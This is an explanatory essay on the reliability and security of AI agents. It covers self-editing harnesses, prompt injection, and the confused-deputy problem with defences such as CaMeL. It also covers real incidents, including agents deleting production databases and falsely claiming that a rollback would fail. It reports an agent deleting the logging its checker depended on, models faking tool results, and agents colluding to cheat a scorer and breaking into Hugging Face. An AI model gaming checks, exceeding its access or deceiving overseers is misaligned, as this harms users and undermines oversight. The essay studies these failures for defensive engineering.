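An agent that edits its harness is changing code, and it can run tests on the result. In theory it could do better than that. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for an agent built on a language model, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark. Their system works as follows:

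1. Choose an agent from an archive, which at first contains only one. Agents with high scores and few descendants are more likely to be chosen.
2. Have the agent read the logs of its own benchmark runs and propose a new feature.
3. Have it add the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

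The model's weights stayed fixed, so only the harness changed. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. The improved agents could replace part of a file without rewriting the rest, and they made several attempts at a task and picked the best. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Newer models score much higher, but this comparison used the same model before and after. The best agent from SWE-bench also raised the success rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, from 19.0% to 59.5%.

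Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped. Two of the eventual winner's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. When the researchers kept only the latest version, a bad edit made every later improvement harder.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. To detect this, the harness put special markers around every real tool call in the log, and a checker searched the model's own text for the same markers, since any found there had to be fake. The researchers hid the checker's code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

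One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements, such as removing invented results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it deleted the code that logged the markers the checker looked for. The model kept inventing results, but the checker could no longer detect them.

The agent couldn't edit the checker, but it could edit the code that produced the checker's evidence. A monitor on the refund agent would have the same weakness if the agent could change how the harness records its trace. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design so that the agent can also edit the procedure for generating improvements, which makes it even more important to prevent the agent from altering the evidence.

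### Repeated revisions by a model

The Darwin Gödel Machine at least tested each edit. Several studies have examined how code changes when a model revises it repeatedly with weaker checks or none. These studies concern ordinary programs, but an agent that edits its own harness does the same kind of work.

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten programs in which reviewers and scanning tools had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of request, with no human review, producing 400 versions. Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five rounds. Programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first round and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to a total of 158 vulnerabilities, and even requests to improve security led to 38. In one case, the model removed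 a check on data size to make the program faster, and by the seventh round it had written its own memory manager with several serious flaws.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on 24 programs. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of the revision histories ended with more vulnerabilities than they began with. On a measure that counted only serious flaws, the rates for three other models were lower, at 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The size of the problem depends on the model and on what counts as a vulnerability.

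In another test, revisions were rejected if an automatic scanner found a new flaw in them. The number of flaws the scanner found stopped rising, but another model that reviewed the code found hidden losses of security in 20.8% of revision histories, compared with 12.5% without the scanner. For example, when asked to simplify a program, the model revising it deleted a function that validated users' input. The scanner recognised only known patterns of bad code, so it didn't detect the missing safeguard.

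Repeated changes can also break a program's ordinary behaviour. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 542 small tasks, each followed by seven requests for changes. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they extended a correct reference program for one round than when they kept building on their own code. Even the best agents often broke something that had worked before.

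### Why test evidence expires

Suppose each edit has a 0.5% chance of adding a fault, independently of the others. The chance that n edits add none is

P(no fault) = (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

The chance that no edit has added a fault falls to 90% after 21 edits, 50% after 138, and about 37% (0.995²⁰⁰) after 200. If the shop handles 50 refunds a day and the agent writes a note after each one, it will reach 200 edits in four days.

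The 0.5% is invented, but it isn't especially pessimistic for code that nobody reviews. In the three-model comparison by Chen, Bian and colleagues, the scanner's count of vulnerabilities rose in 1.9% to 3.4% of individual revisions. At 1.9%, the chance of making 200 edits without a fault would be about 2%. A one-line note is usually a much smaller change than those revisions, but the damaged-kettle note was also one line.

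Edits also aren't independent. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), agents did the same task in projects that differed only in how secure the existing code was, and they tended to copy insecure patterns into the new code. Further faults may therefore follow more quickly after the first, though this wouldn't change the 37%, which depends only on the chance of a first fault.

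Engineers therefore need to record which version of the agent each test result applies to. Thirty thousand clean runs might support a claim of at most one wrong refund in 10,000, but only for the notes file the agent had during those runs. After patching an ordinary program, engineers can retest only the code that depends on the change. But the refund agent receives its whole notes file in every run, so any note may affect any refund. If the agent received only the notes on the current order, the shop would have much less to retest.

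Rerunning the same tests doesn't fully restore the evidence either. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent on the Polyglot benchmark solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7% of the full set. A drop like this is normal when somebody picks the highest of many noisy scores. An agent that keeps whichever notes help it pass the shop's tests will gradually fit those tests, so the shop should reserve some tests that play no part in choosing the notes.

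### Snapshots and retesting

A useful snapshot covers every layer that can change: the notes, instructions, skills, harness code, and the model's name and version. Each trace should record which snapshot the agent used. Otherwise, an engineer investigating a wrong refund may be reading a notes file that has changed since the refund was issued.

With snapshots, the engineer can find the edit responsible by repeatedly testing the version halfway between a good one and a bad one. Eight tests are enough to search 200 edits. Each test takes several runs, because the agent's output is sampled and the fault may not appear every time. If the fault causes a wrong refund in one run in ten, a version has to pass 29 runs before the engineer can be 95% confident that it is clean. The whole search could then take 232 runs, or about 77 minutes at 20 seconds each. The search works best when a single note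 is to blame, and it may mislead when two notes cause trouble only together.

Restoring the version from before the bad edit also discards every useful note written since. Deleting only the bad note keeps the others, but some of them may repeat it, as the second customer's note did. Recording where each note came from helps. Some effects remain whatever the shop restores, such as the loss of £42 to a customer who kept the kettle. Barke and Murali distinguish violations an agent can recover from, such as relying on an outdated lookup, from those it can't, such as sending an email.

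Retesting before a change takes effect is safer. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the only remedy that helped every model was to rerun the earlier tests after each change and, if any failed, return to the last good version and try again. This raised DeepSeek-V3's final success rate from 75.8% to 87.9%. Guo and colleagues propose a similar rule for an agent's written security principles, keeping a revision only if new runs show that the agent's code has become more secure and works about as often as before. Their method lowered the rate at which agents repeated an earlier type of flaw from 26.7% to 11.5%.

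Such a gate stops only the faults its tests detect. If it catches 80% of the faults in the earlier example, the chance that 200 edits leave none behind rises from 37% to 82%. The gate also has to test for harm separately from usefulness. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, puts this as "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence". Saving skills made agents better at harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations that Mao and colleagues tried, but it also made them complete more malicious tasks in 17 of the 21.

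For the refund agent, it would be reasonable to collect new notes in a draft file and test them together each night. The tests could pair every exception that staff have approved with a similar case they would refuse. Barke and Murali also suggest turning failed traces into regression tests once a person has reviewed them. The first cracked lid that the agent refunded without a return would then become a permanent test.

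### Would competent engineers allow it?

In 2024, the commenter who used the Cybertruck's steering motors as an example of good engineering also argued that engineers using current techniques could not let an AI component modify itself in a system with real authority. Engineers measure how often a component fails, and those measurements apply only if the component stays the same. Manheim doubted that people were building AI systems this carefully.

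The commenter's argument is strong as advice, and the arithmetic of expiring tests supports it, but it has held up less well as a prediction. The commenter had frozen weights in mind. The coding agents in these studies do run on fixed weights, but their makers let them keep memories and skills, which can change what they do almost as much as new weights would. The commenter also contrasted chatbots, which have no authority, with aircraft controls, which have a great deal, and coding agents are somewhere in between. According to figures that Guo and colleagues cite, the share of proposed code changes on GitHub that agents first drafted rose from 17% to more than 40% between March and September 2026. In popular projects, 58.2% of agent-written changes received no explicit review.

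Calling the engineers responsible incompetent would make the claim impossible to refute with any example. More likely, many of them think of notes as data, and saved experience often does make an agent more useful.

A narrower rule would fit the evidence better, namely that an agent may change itself only where something it can't change limits the damage. The refund agent could keep writing notes about late deliveries or which lids tend to crack, as long as it couldn't edit the refund tool, the monitor, the trace or the approvals in the order records. A bad note might still lead it to promise a refund that the tool then blocks. The shop would have an annoyed customer, but it wouldn't have refunded a kettle that was never returned.

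## What changes when an agent has broad access to tools?

A bad note in the agent's file, an unlucky draw of tokens, or a dishonest message from a customer costs the shop money only if the agent then uses a tool to make a payment. Tests can estimate how often the agent goes wrong, but how much harm it can do depends on its tools.

### From failure rates to losses

Suppose a large American retailer adopts the refund agent and runs it 100,000 times a day. If 0.1% of runs end in a wrong action, the retailer can expect about 100 wrong actions a day. If each one is a single refund, and the refund tool rejects any amount above $50, they will cost at most $5,000:

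100,000 × 0.001 × $50 = $5,000

If a refund tool accepts any amount, the loss from a mistake has no fixed limit. An agent that leaves out the decimal point in $42.00 could refund $4,200 for a kettle, and the failure rate does not measure how large the worst mistake could be. A cap on each refund limits that loss, and it is easier to rely on than the failure rate because an engineer can read the code that enforces it.

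A cap on each refund doesn't limit the number of refunds. A run that gets stuck in a loop and pays $50 two hundred times costs $10,000. A limit on the day's total wouldn't help much, because legitimate refunds on this scale could come to $4 million a day and the limit would have to be higher. The price rule, which limits total refunds on each order to what the customer paid, is much tighter.

None of these limits affects the other tools. If some of the 100 wrong actions are emails that contain another customer's address, nobody can predict how much harm they will cause.

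The figure of 100 also applies only to a normal mix of customers. Someone who finds a message that fools the agent can send it repeatedly, and the agent may fail on that message far more often than 0.1% of the time.

### Permissions that combine badly

The usual way to limit a program's access is least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this rule in 1975, writing that every program should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *Principle of Least Privilege*, an online note on delegating authority, points out that the rule considers each permission in isolation, which makes it easy to apply but also limits it.

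The refund agent passes such a check. It needs to look up orders and send emails. The lookup tool can't send anything outside the shop, and the email tool has no access to customer records. But an agent with both tools can email one customer another customer's name and address, as in the earlier example with order 7290.

Checking every pair of tools is possible when there are only a few. Five tools make 10 pairs, and 50 tools make 1,225. Harm can also take more than two steps, however, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With k tools and L calls,

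number of sequences = kᴸ

An agent with five tools can make 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, different sequences of ten calls. A sixth tool raises this to about 60 million, and 50 tools raise it to nearly 100 quadrillion. These figures exclude differences in the arguments to each call.

An agent with broad tool access can take actions in any order unless something outside the model blocks it. An ordinary program can also have an enormous number of paths, but its source code rules out most orders of events.

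The shop can block the harmful sequences without testing every sequence. It could have the email tool send only to the address on the current order and include only details from that order. Restricting the address takes a few lines of code, but restricting the details is harder because the harness would have to track where each piece of text came from.

### Why prompt injection differs from database injection

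Prompt injection turns these combinations into a security problem because it lets an outsider influence which tools the agent calls. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that engineers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds each command by pasting a visitor's input into it. If the visitor types SQL where the site expects an order number, the database may run it. Such attacks have existed for nearly 30 years, and David C writes that they peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

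Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and supplies the visitor's input separately. The database then treats the input as a value, even if it looks exactly like a command.

A language model has no such gap, because the shop's instructions and the customer's message reach it as one sequence of tokens. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label the customer's message as data, but the labels are tokens too. Filters that look for known phrases are weak because an attacker can always reword the request.

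David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be, so language models may be a poor fit for some systems. In June 2026, a researcher at OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

This is a strong argument that models can't offer a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that attack success rates will always be high. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 949 attacks each. Without any protection outside the model, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 949 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The researchers warn against treating the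 result as evidence of general robustness, since large trials with attackers who adapt have found some success against every leading model tested.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a different kind of security problem, in which the model is a confused deputy, a program that has authority from one party and mistakenly uses it on behalf of another. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers.

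Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing information.

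Hardy says the code for writing the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the compiler gained permission to write to the system directory. The compiler then had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with a capability from the company and its debugging output with one from the user. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

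Part of this remedy works for the refund agent. At the start of a conversation about order 7316, the harness could supply a refund tool that works only on that order and takes no order number. A customer then couldn't use the tool to get a refund on somebody else's order by mentioning it. But the model still decides whether to call the tool, and the customer's message can influence that decision.

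Hardy's compiler did its two jobs in separate pieces of code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. But a model computes a refund request from the whole context, and nothing in the request shows whether the shop's instructions or the customer's message led to it. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

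The shop can therefore test the refund tool by asking whether it would put the tool on its website for anyone to use. If the tool refunds only items that have arrived, never more than the price, and only to the card used for the purchase, it is much like the self-service returns page that many shops already have. The shop would never publish a tool that accepts any amount and any bank account, so it shouldn't connect one to an agent that reads customers' messages.

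David C also quotes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and another developer, under which a model's privileges drop to those of anyone whose information it processes. An assistant reading email from strangers could then do only what those strangers could do themselves. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

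### Plans made before the agent reads anything

The strongest argument against the NCSC's pessimism is that a system can separate commands from data even if the model inside it can't. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow, to different degrees, the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

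| Design | How it limits untrusted text | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | What goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
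| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while a second reads untrusted text and has no tools | The text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, which can call tools and models without tools | The data that the program handles |
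| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The first step, which turns the message into a query |

CaMeL, which Peters-Gill and colleagues studied, combines the dual-LLM design with code written in advance. Suppose a manager asks it to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague named Julie. It would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the manager's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program.
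2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the applicants' records. It keeps them in a variable, so the planning model never receives their contents.
3. The program passes the records to a second model, which has no tools, and gets back a summary.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the values came from and whether the security policy allows the call.

An applicant could hide in a CV an instruction to send the records elsewhere. The second model might include the instruction in its summary, but no step in the program would carry it out. The program is like an SQL command, with the applicants' records as the values inserted into it.

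Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. On average across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. In every attack that still succeeded, the first agent handled the hostile text safely as data, but then pasted it into a message to another agent. The second agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and planned accordingly. The system was therefore insecure even though each agent was secure by itself. The researchers then gave agents separate channels for instructions and data, and had the interpreter reject any instruction that contained a tool's output. After that, none of the attacks succeeded.

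This protection made the agents less useful. On 112 industrial tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. The loss may therefore keep shrinking as models improve, though a 13-point drop is still large for a company that depends on the work.

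CaMeL has this drawback partly because its planner has to write the code for interpreting a tool's output before any output exists, while a normal agent can look at the output and then decide how to read it. The researchers had to add an exact description of every tool's output to get reasonable results. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), isolating untrusted text also makes it harder for agents to combine information from several sources.

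Even when the plan is fixed, hostile text can influence the contents of each call. If the plan is to pay an invoice, for instance, the text might change the account number. CaMeL can block this with a suitable security policy, but the tests didn't use any policies. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that somebody has to write such a policy for each task. To avoid that work, it proposes defining security by comparing what an agent does under attack with what it does on the same task without an attack.

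*CapLite* (2026), a defence for small models, deals with the account number by requiring sensitive arguments to match the user's own request. Without the component that enforces this, the success rate on harmless tasks was 5.6 points higher, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. *Twin Agent* (2026) lets one agent explore untrusted material and pass short hints to another that can act. It keeps much of the original usefulness and substantially lowers the success rate of attacks, but offers no formal guarantee.

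A further difficulty with the refund agent is that its requests come from customers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that plan-then-execute gives no protection against an injection in the user's own request. The shop would have to write the plan, which would be to look up the order, check the return, pay the refund and send an email. These steps hardly change from one customer to the next, so a programmer could write them once as ordinary code and use a model only to read the messages and word the replies. The safest refund agent would therefore be mostly a conventional program, and the shop wouldn't lose much because refunds are predictable.

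### Two deleted databases

An agent with broad access can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking it. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a company whose product builds software from descriptions in English. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without a person's approval, but it still had access to delete the data.

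The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin later wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, that "the rollback did work". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several changes, including better rollbacks, a mode in which the agent can only plan, and automatic separation of the development and live databases. The separation is the most convincing change because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

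A similar accident in 2026 is unusually well documented because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. On 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when a password or key didn't match, and that it deleted a storage volume to solve the problem.

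Nobody had given the agent a tool for deleting data. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also let its holder delete volumes. The agent sent one command to Railway, the hosting company, and the live data was gone in nine seconds. Railway stored the backups with the volume, so they seemed to be gone too, and the latest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

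Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the request carried a valid token and that the system deleted the volume immediately. On Railway's website, the same action had a 48-hour delay during which the user could cancel it. The API had no delay, but Railway has since added one. The company also keeps separate disaster backups and recovered the data within days.

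Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but that its website didn't make this option obvious. Both could be partly right. Crane wanted a token that could only manage domains, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe one, but a token restricted to the test environment might have protected the live data.

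Recovering the data didn't undo all the harm. On the Saturday after the deletion, rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In both cases the agent wrote an explanation afterwards. Replit's agent mentioned panicking, and Cursor's listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. Such an explanation can't replace the trace, just as an agent's closing message can't. Replit's agent was also wrong about the rollback.

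Asking a person to approve each dangerous action would probably have helped PocketOS, but people sometimes approve harmful actions. In February 2026, Claude Code told the owner of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, that it was about to run a command that destroys everything a configuration tool manages. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the owner recalls that the plan "looked logical", "So I didn't stop the agent". The command destroyed the provider's live systems. Amazon's cloud service later restored a copy of the data, according to the AI Incident Database. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

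### Access that nobody can list in advance

Engineers developed most of the useful precautions for agents with broad tool access while working on ordinary software. Least privilege, isolation, spending limits and reversible actions carry over to agents because they work whatever caused the harmful action. For example, a $50 cap on refunds stops a $4,200 refund whether it comes from a typing error, an unlucky token sampled by the model, or fraud.

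Reversible actions are particularly valuable when failures are hard to predict. If the American retailer holds every refund for a day, and a nightly check finds 80% of the wrong ones, the most it can expect to lose falls from $5,000 a day to $1,000. Honest customers wait an extra day for their refunds. The retailer could delay emails in the same way.

Least privilege is more important for an agent than for an ordinary program. A conventional program with too many permissions often does no harm for years because none of its code uses the extra ones. Crane's token had also done no harm while it sat in a file. A script for managing domains would never have searched the disk for a way to delete a volume, but an agent trying to finish a task may use any permission it finds. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents even found ways around limits on their access.

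The rule is also harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, because it assumes that somebody knows what the job requires. The shop can list the five tools that refunds require, but people value a general-purpose agent because they can give it jobs whose steps they don't know yet. A coding agent usually has a shell, a single tool that can run almost any command on the computer. Through the shell, it also gains the permissions of every password and token it can find. A list of PocketOS's tools would have given Crane little warning of what happened.

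*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a job that some engineers want to give agents, which is to respond first when an online service breaks down. To repair anything, the agents need permission to change the live system without waiting for a person. Engineers can't list the necessary changes in advance, and if they could, they might be able to write a script for each one instead. Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents, but worries about one that is too complex for them. Their attempts could make it worse before anyone steps in, and the staff might even have to fight the agents while working out what had happened. This is a prediction, but the PocketOS agent did delete the volume while trying to fix something else.

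One compromise is to grant permissions for each task instead of permanently. CaMeL does something like this, since its program lists the possible calls after the user makes a request but before the agent reads anything untrusted. This works well for a request to send today's schedule to a colleague, but much less well for a request to find out why the website is down. The right repair depends on what the agent reads in error messages and logs, and outsiders can influence some of that text. In that case, the system has to ask a person, give up, or let untrusted text affect the plan.

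Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. Later evidence mostly supports them, although CaMeL hinders stronger models less, which suggests that the range of jobs with a safe design will grow. For other jobs, a company can limit the damage by giving the agent a copy of the live system to work on, keeping passwords off its computer, storing backups where its access tokens don't work, and delaying every permanent deletion.

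## Are an agent's failures random faults or purposeful behaviour?

Probably the deepest objection to treating agents as buggy software is that an agent can pursue a mistaken aim competently, and may try another route if somebody blocks the first. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had run into a password problem and found its own way around it. Ordinary bugs don't find ways around obstacles, so a programmer who blocks a mix-up between pounds and pence has dealt with it.

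Having an aim in this sense doesn't require feelings or consciousness. If a driver enters the wrong town into a satnav, it will recommend sensible turns towards the wrong place. Closing a road won't help, because the satnav will calculate another route. An engineer can find the destination in the satnav's memory and change it, but an agent's aim may come from its instructions, its training or something in its context, and engineers have no reliable way to look it up in the weights.

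The difference matters when engineers design safeguards. Suppose there are ten ways to get the shop's money to a customer who has returned nothing, and the shop's block on each has a 5% chance of not working. A random fault that leads to just one of the ten will get through 5% of the time. If the blocks fail independently, an agent that tries all ten will get through much more often:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

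### Systematic error and scatter

One way to look for aims is to run the same task many times and see whether the errors agree. Statisticians divide error into bias, which is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the results scatter around their own average. For a refund x when the correct amount is £42,

average of (x − 42)² = (average of x − 42)² + variance of x

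Here are three imaginary refund agents:

| Refunds over many runs | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always £50 | 64 | 0 | 64 | 0% |
| £34 or £50, equally often | 0 | 64 | 64 | 100% |
| £42 or £50, equally often | 16 | 16 | 32 | 50% |

The agent that always pays £50 might have an aim, such as keeping customers happy, but it might also be adding an £8 delivery charge by mistake. Many ordinary bugs are pure bias, because a deterministic program makes the same mistake every time. So a consistent error doesn't prove that the agent has an aim.

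### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) made the best-known attempt to measure this split in *The Hot Mess of AI*, research from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They asked whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal. They define error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, as in the last column of the table.

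They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, real programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, changing the random seed and, for the knowledge questions, the worked examples in the prompt. In the main tests on those questions, the leading models gave a probability for every option, so the researchers used a version of the formula for probabilities:

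error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y is the correct answer, f is the model's set of probabilities in one run, f̄ is a kind of average of f over all the runs, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. On the programming tasks, the researchers compared which unit tests the model's code passed from run to run.

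In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split each question's answers at the median amount of reasoning. The answers with more reasoning were considerably more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but slightly less consistent ones on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it steadily over many steps.

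In their blog post on the work, Hägele and colleagues call the result for long tasks their most robust finding. They see it as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

Critics mostly objected to that last step. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that a rock would count as perfectly coherent by this definition, and so would a broken model that always gives the same answer. A model that rarely errs can also score as highly incoherent, because the measure is a share of the model's remaining error, however small that error is. RobertM adds that the small networks in the optimiser experiment had a high bias because they lacked ability, which is little evidence of what a capable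 system would try to do.

One of the researchers replied to RobertM, agreeing that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and distinguished it from whether the errors within a single run are consistent. This distinction is important for agents because an agent could adopt a different mistaken aim in each of 30 runs and pursue each one with great skill. Its errors would look incoherent across the runs, although they were all purposeful.

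*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between long and short answers. For many questions, a short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a longer one could justify several. Answers that follow long reasoning would then vary more with any model, because of the questions themselves. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

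The link between long tasks and scattered errors therefore seems real, but its cause is uncertain. The study also required tasks with known right answers. Hägele and colleagues don't think their tasks had badly specified goals, and they worry that bias would come to dominate in very capable models trained on such goals. An incident five months later looked much more like that kind of bias.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

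In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices studying what the agents had done. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

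The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into practice software through a particular weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Roughly 1,200 agents, many with impossible tasks, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

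Within hours the agents had found a way to get the right answer to any task without doing the work. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject such answers, so they spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. Some tried to swap the practice software for an easier version, some to alter the record, and others to tamper with the scoring. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many of them were already confident that their own task had no proper solution.

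According to METR, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could probably have submitted their answers on the first day and passed. They wrongly believed the check was on, and they tried several routes to defeat it, moving to new ones as they appeared. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Some ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest.

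This is very hard to describe as a collection of random faults, but it was also messy. Agents crashed their own machines, got into conflicts over shared resources, and never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied. A measure of scatter could therefore give opposite results depending on whether it compared the agents' individual actions, which varied enormously, or the aims of those actions, which were mostly the same.

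### What each kind of evidence can establish

The Hot Mess study can estimate the average split between random and systematic errors for particular models and tasks. It can't rule out rare purposeful failures, because a few such runs among thousands would hardly change the average. The study also used models from 2025, and its programming tasks involved single agents that couldn't recruit others.

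The break-in shows that agents can pursue a mistaken aim together for days, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do. The agents had been assigned hacking tasks, and many had a reason to cheat because their tasks were impossible. The 700 attackers also read the same messages, so they can't be counted as independent cases. Most of the activity came from one unreleased model. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, estimates in a short summary with the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of it.

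The evidence about motive comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what caused their actions. This reasoning is more convincing evidence than the apology from Replit's agent, because the agents wrote it before and during the attack and then did what it described. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they say the AI readers were often unreliable. They couldn't run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also had no mandate to study how the behaviour arose in training. So we can be fairly confident about what the agents were trying to do, but not about why training produced a model with this tendency.

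For an engineer, the most useful test of whether a failure is purposeful is to block the action and see whether the agent tries another way to get the same result. Suppose the refund agent refunds a customer for a kettle that is still in the post, and the shop changes the refund tool to reject such payments. If the agent then tells the customer to wait, the block was enough. If it sends a £42 voucher instead, or asks another agent to mark the kettle as received, the problem goes beyond the refund tool, and the shop needs to find out what the agent is trying to achieve. It may simply be following an instruction to close every case the same day.

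### When software recognises a test

An agent's aims can also undermine testing. In at least 96 of the transcripts from the break-in, agents had faked tool results, although the fakes the investigators found were small trials. Models also sometimes recognise tests. During a safety evaluation in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it thought somebody was testing it.

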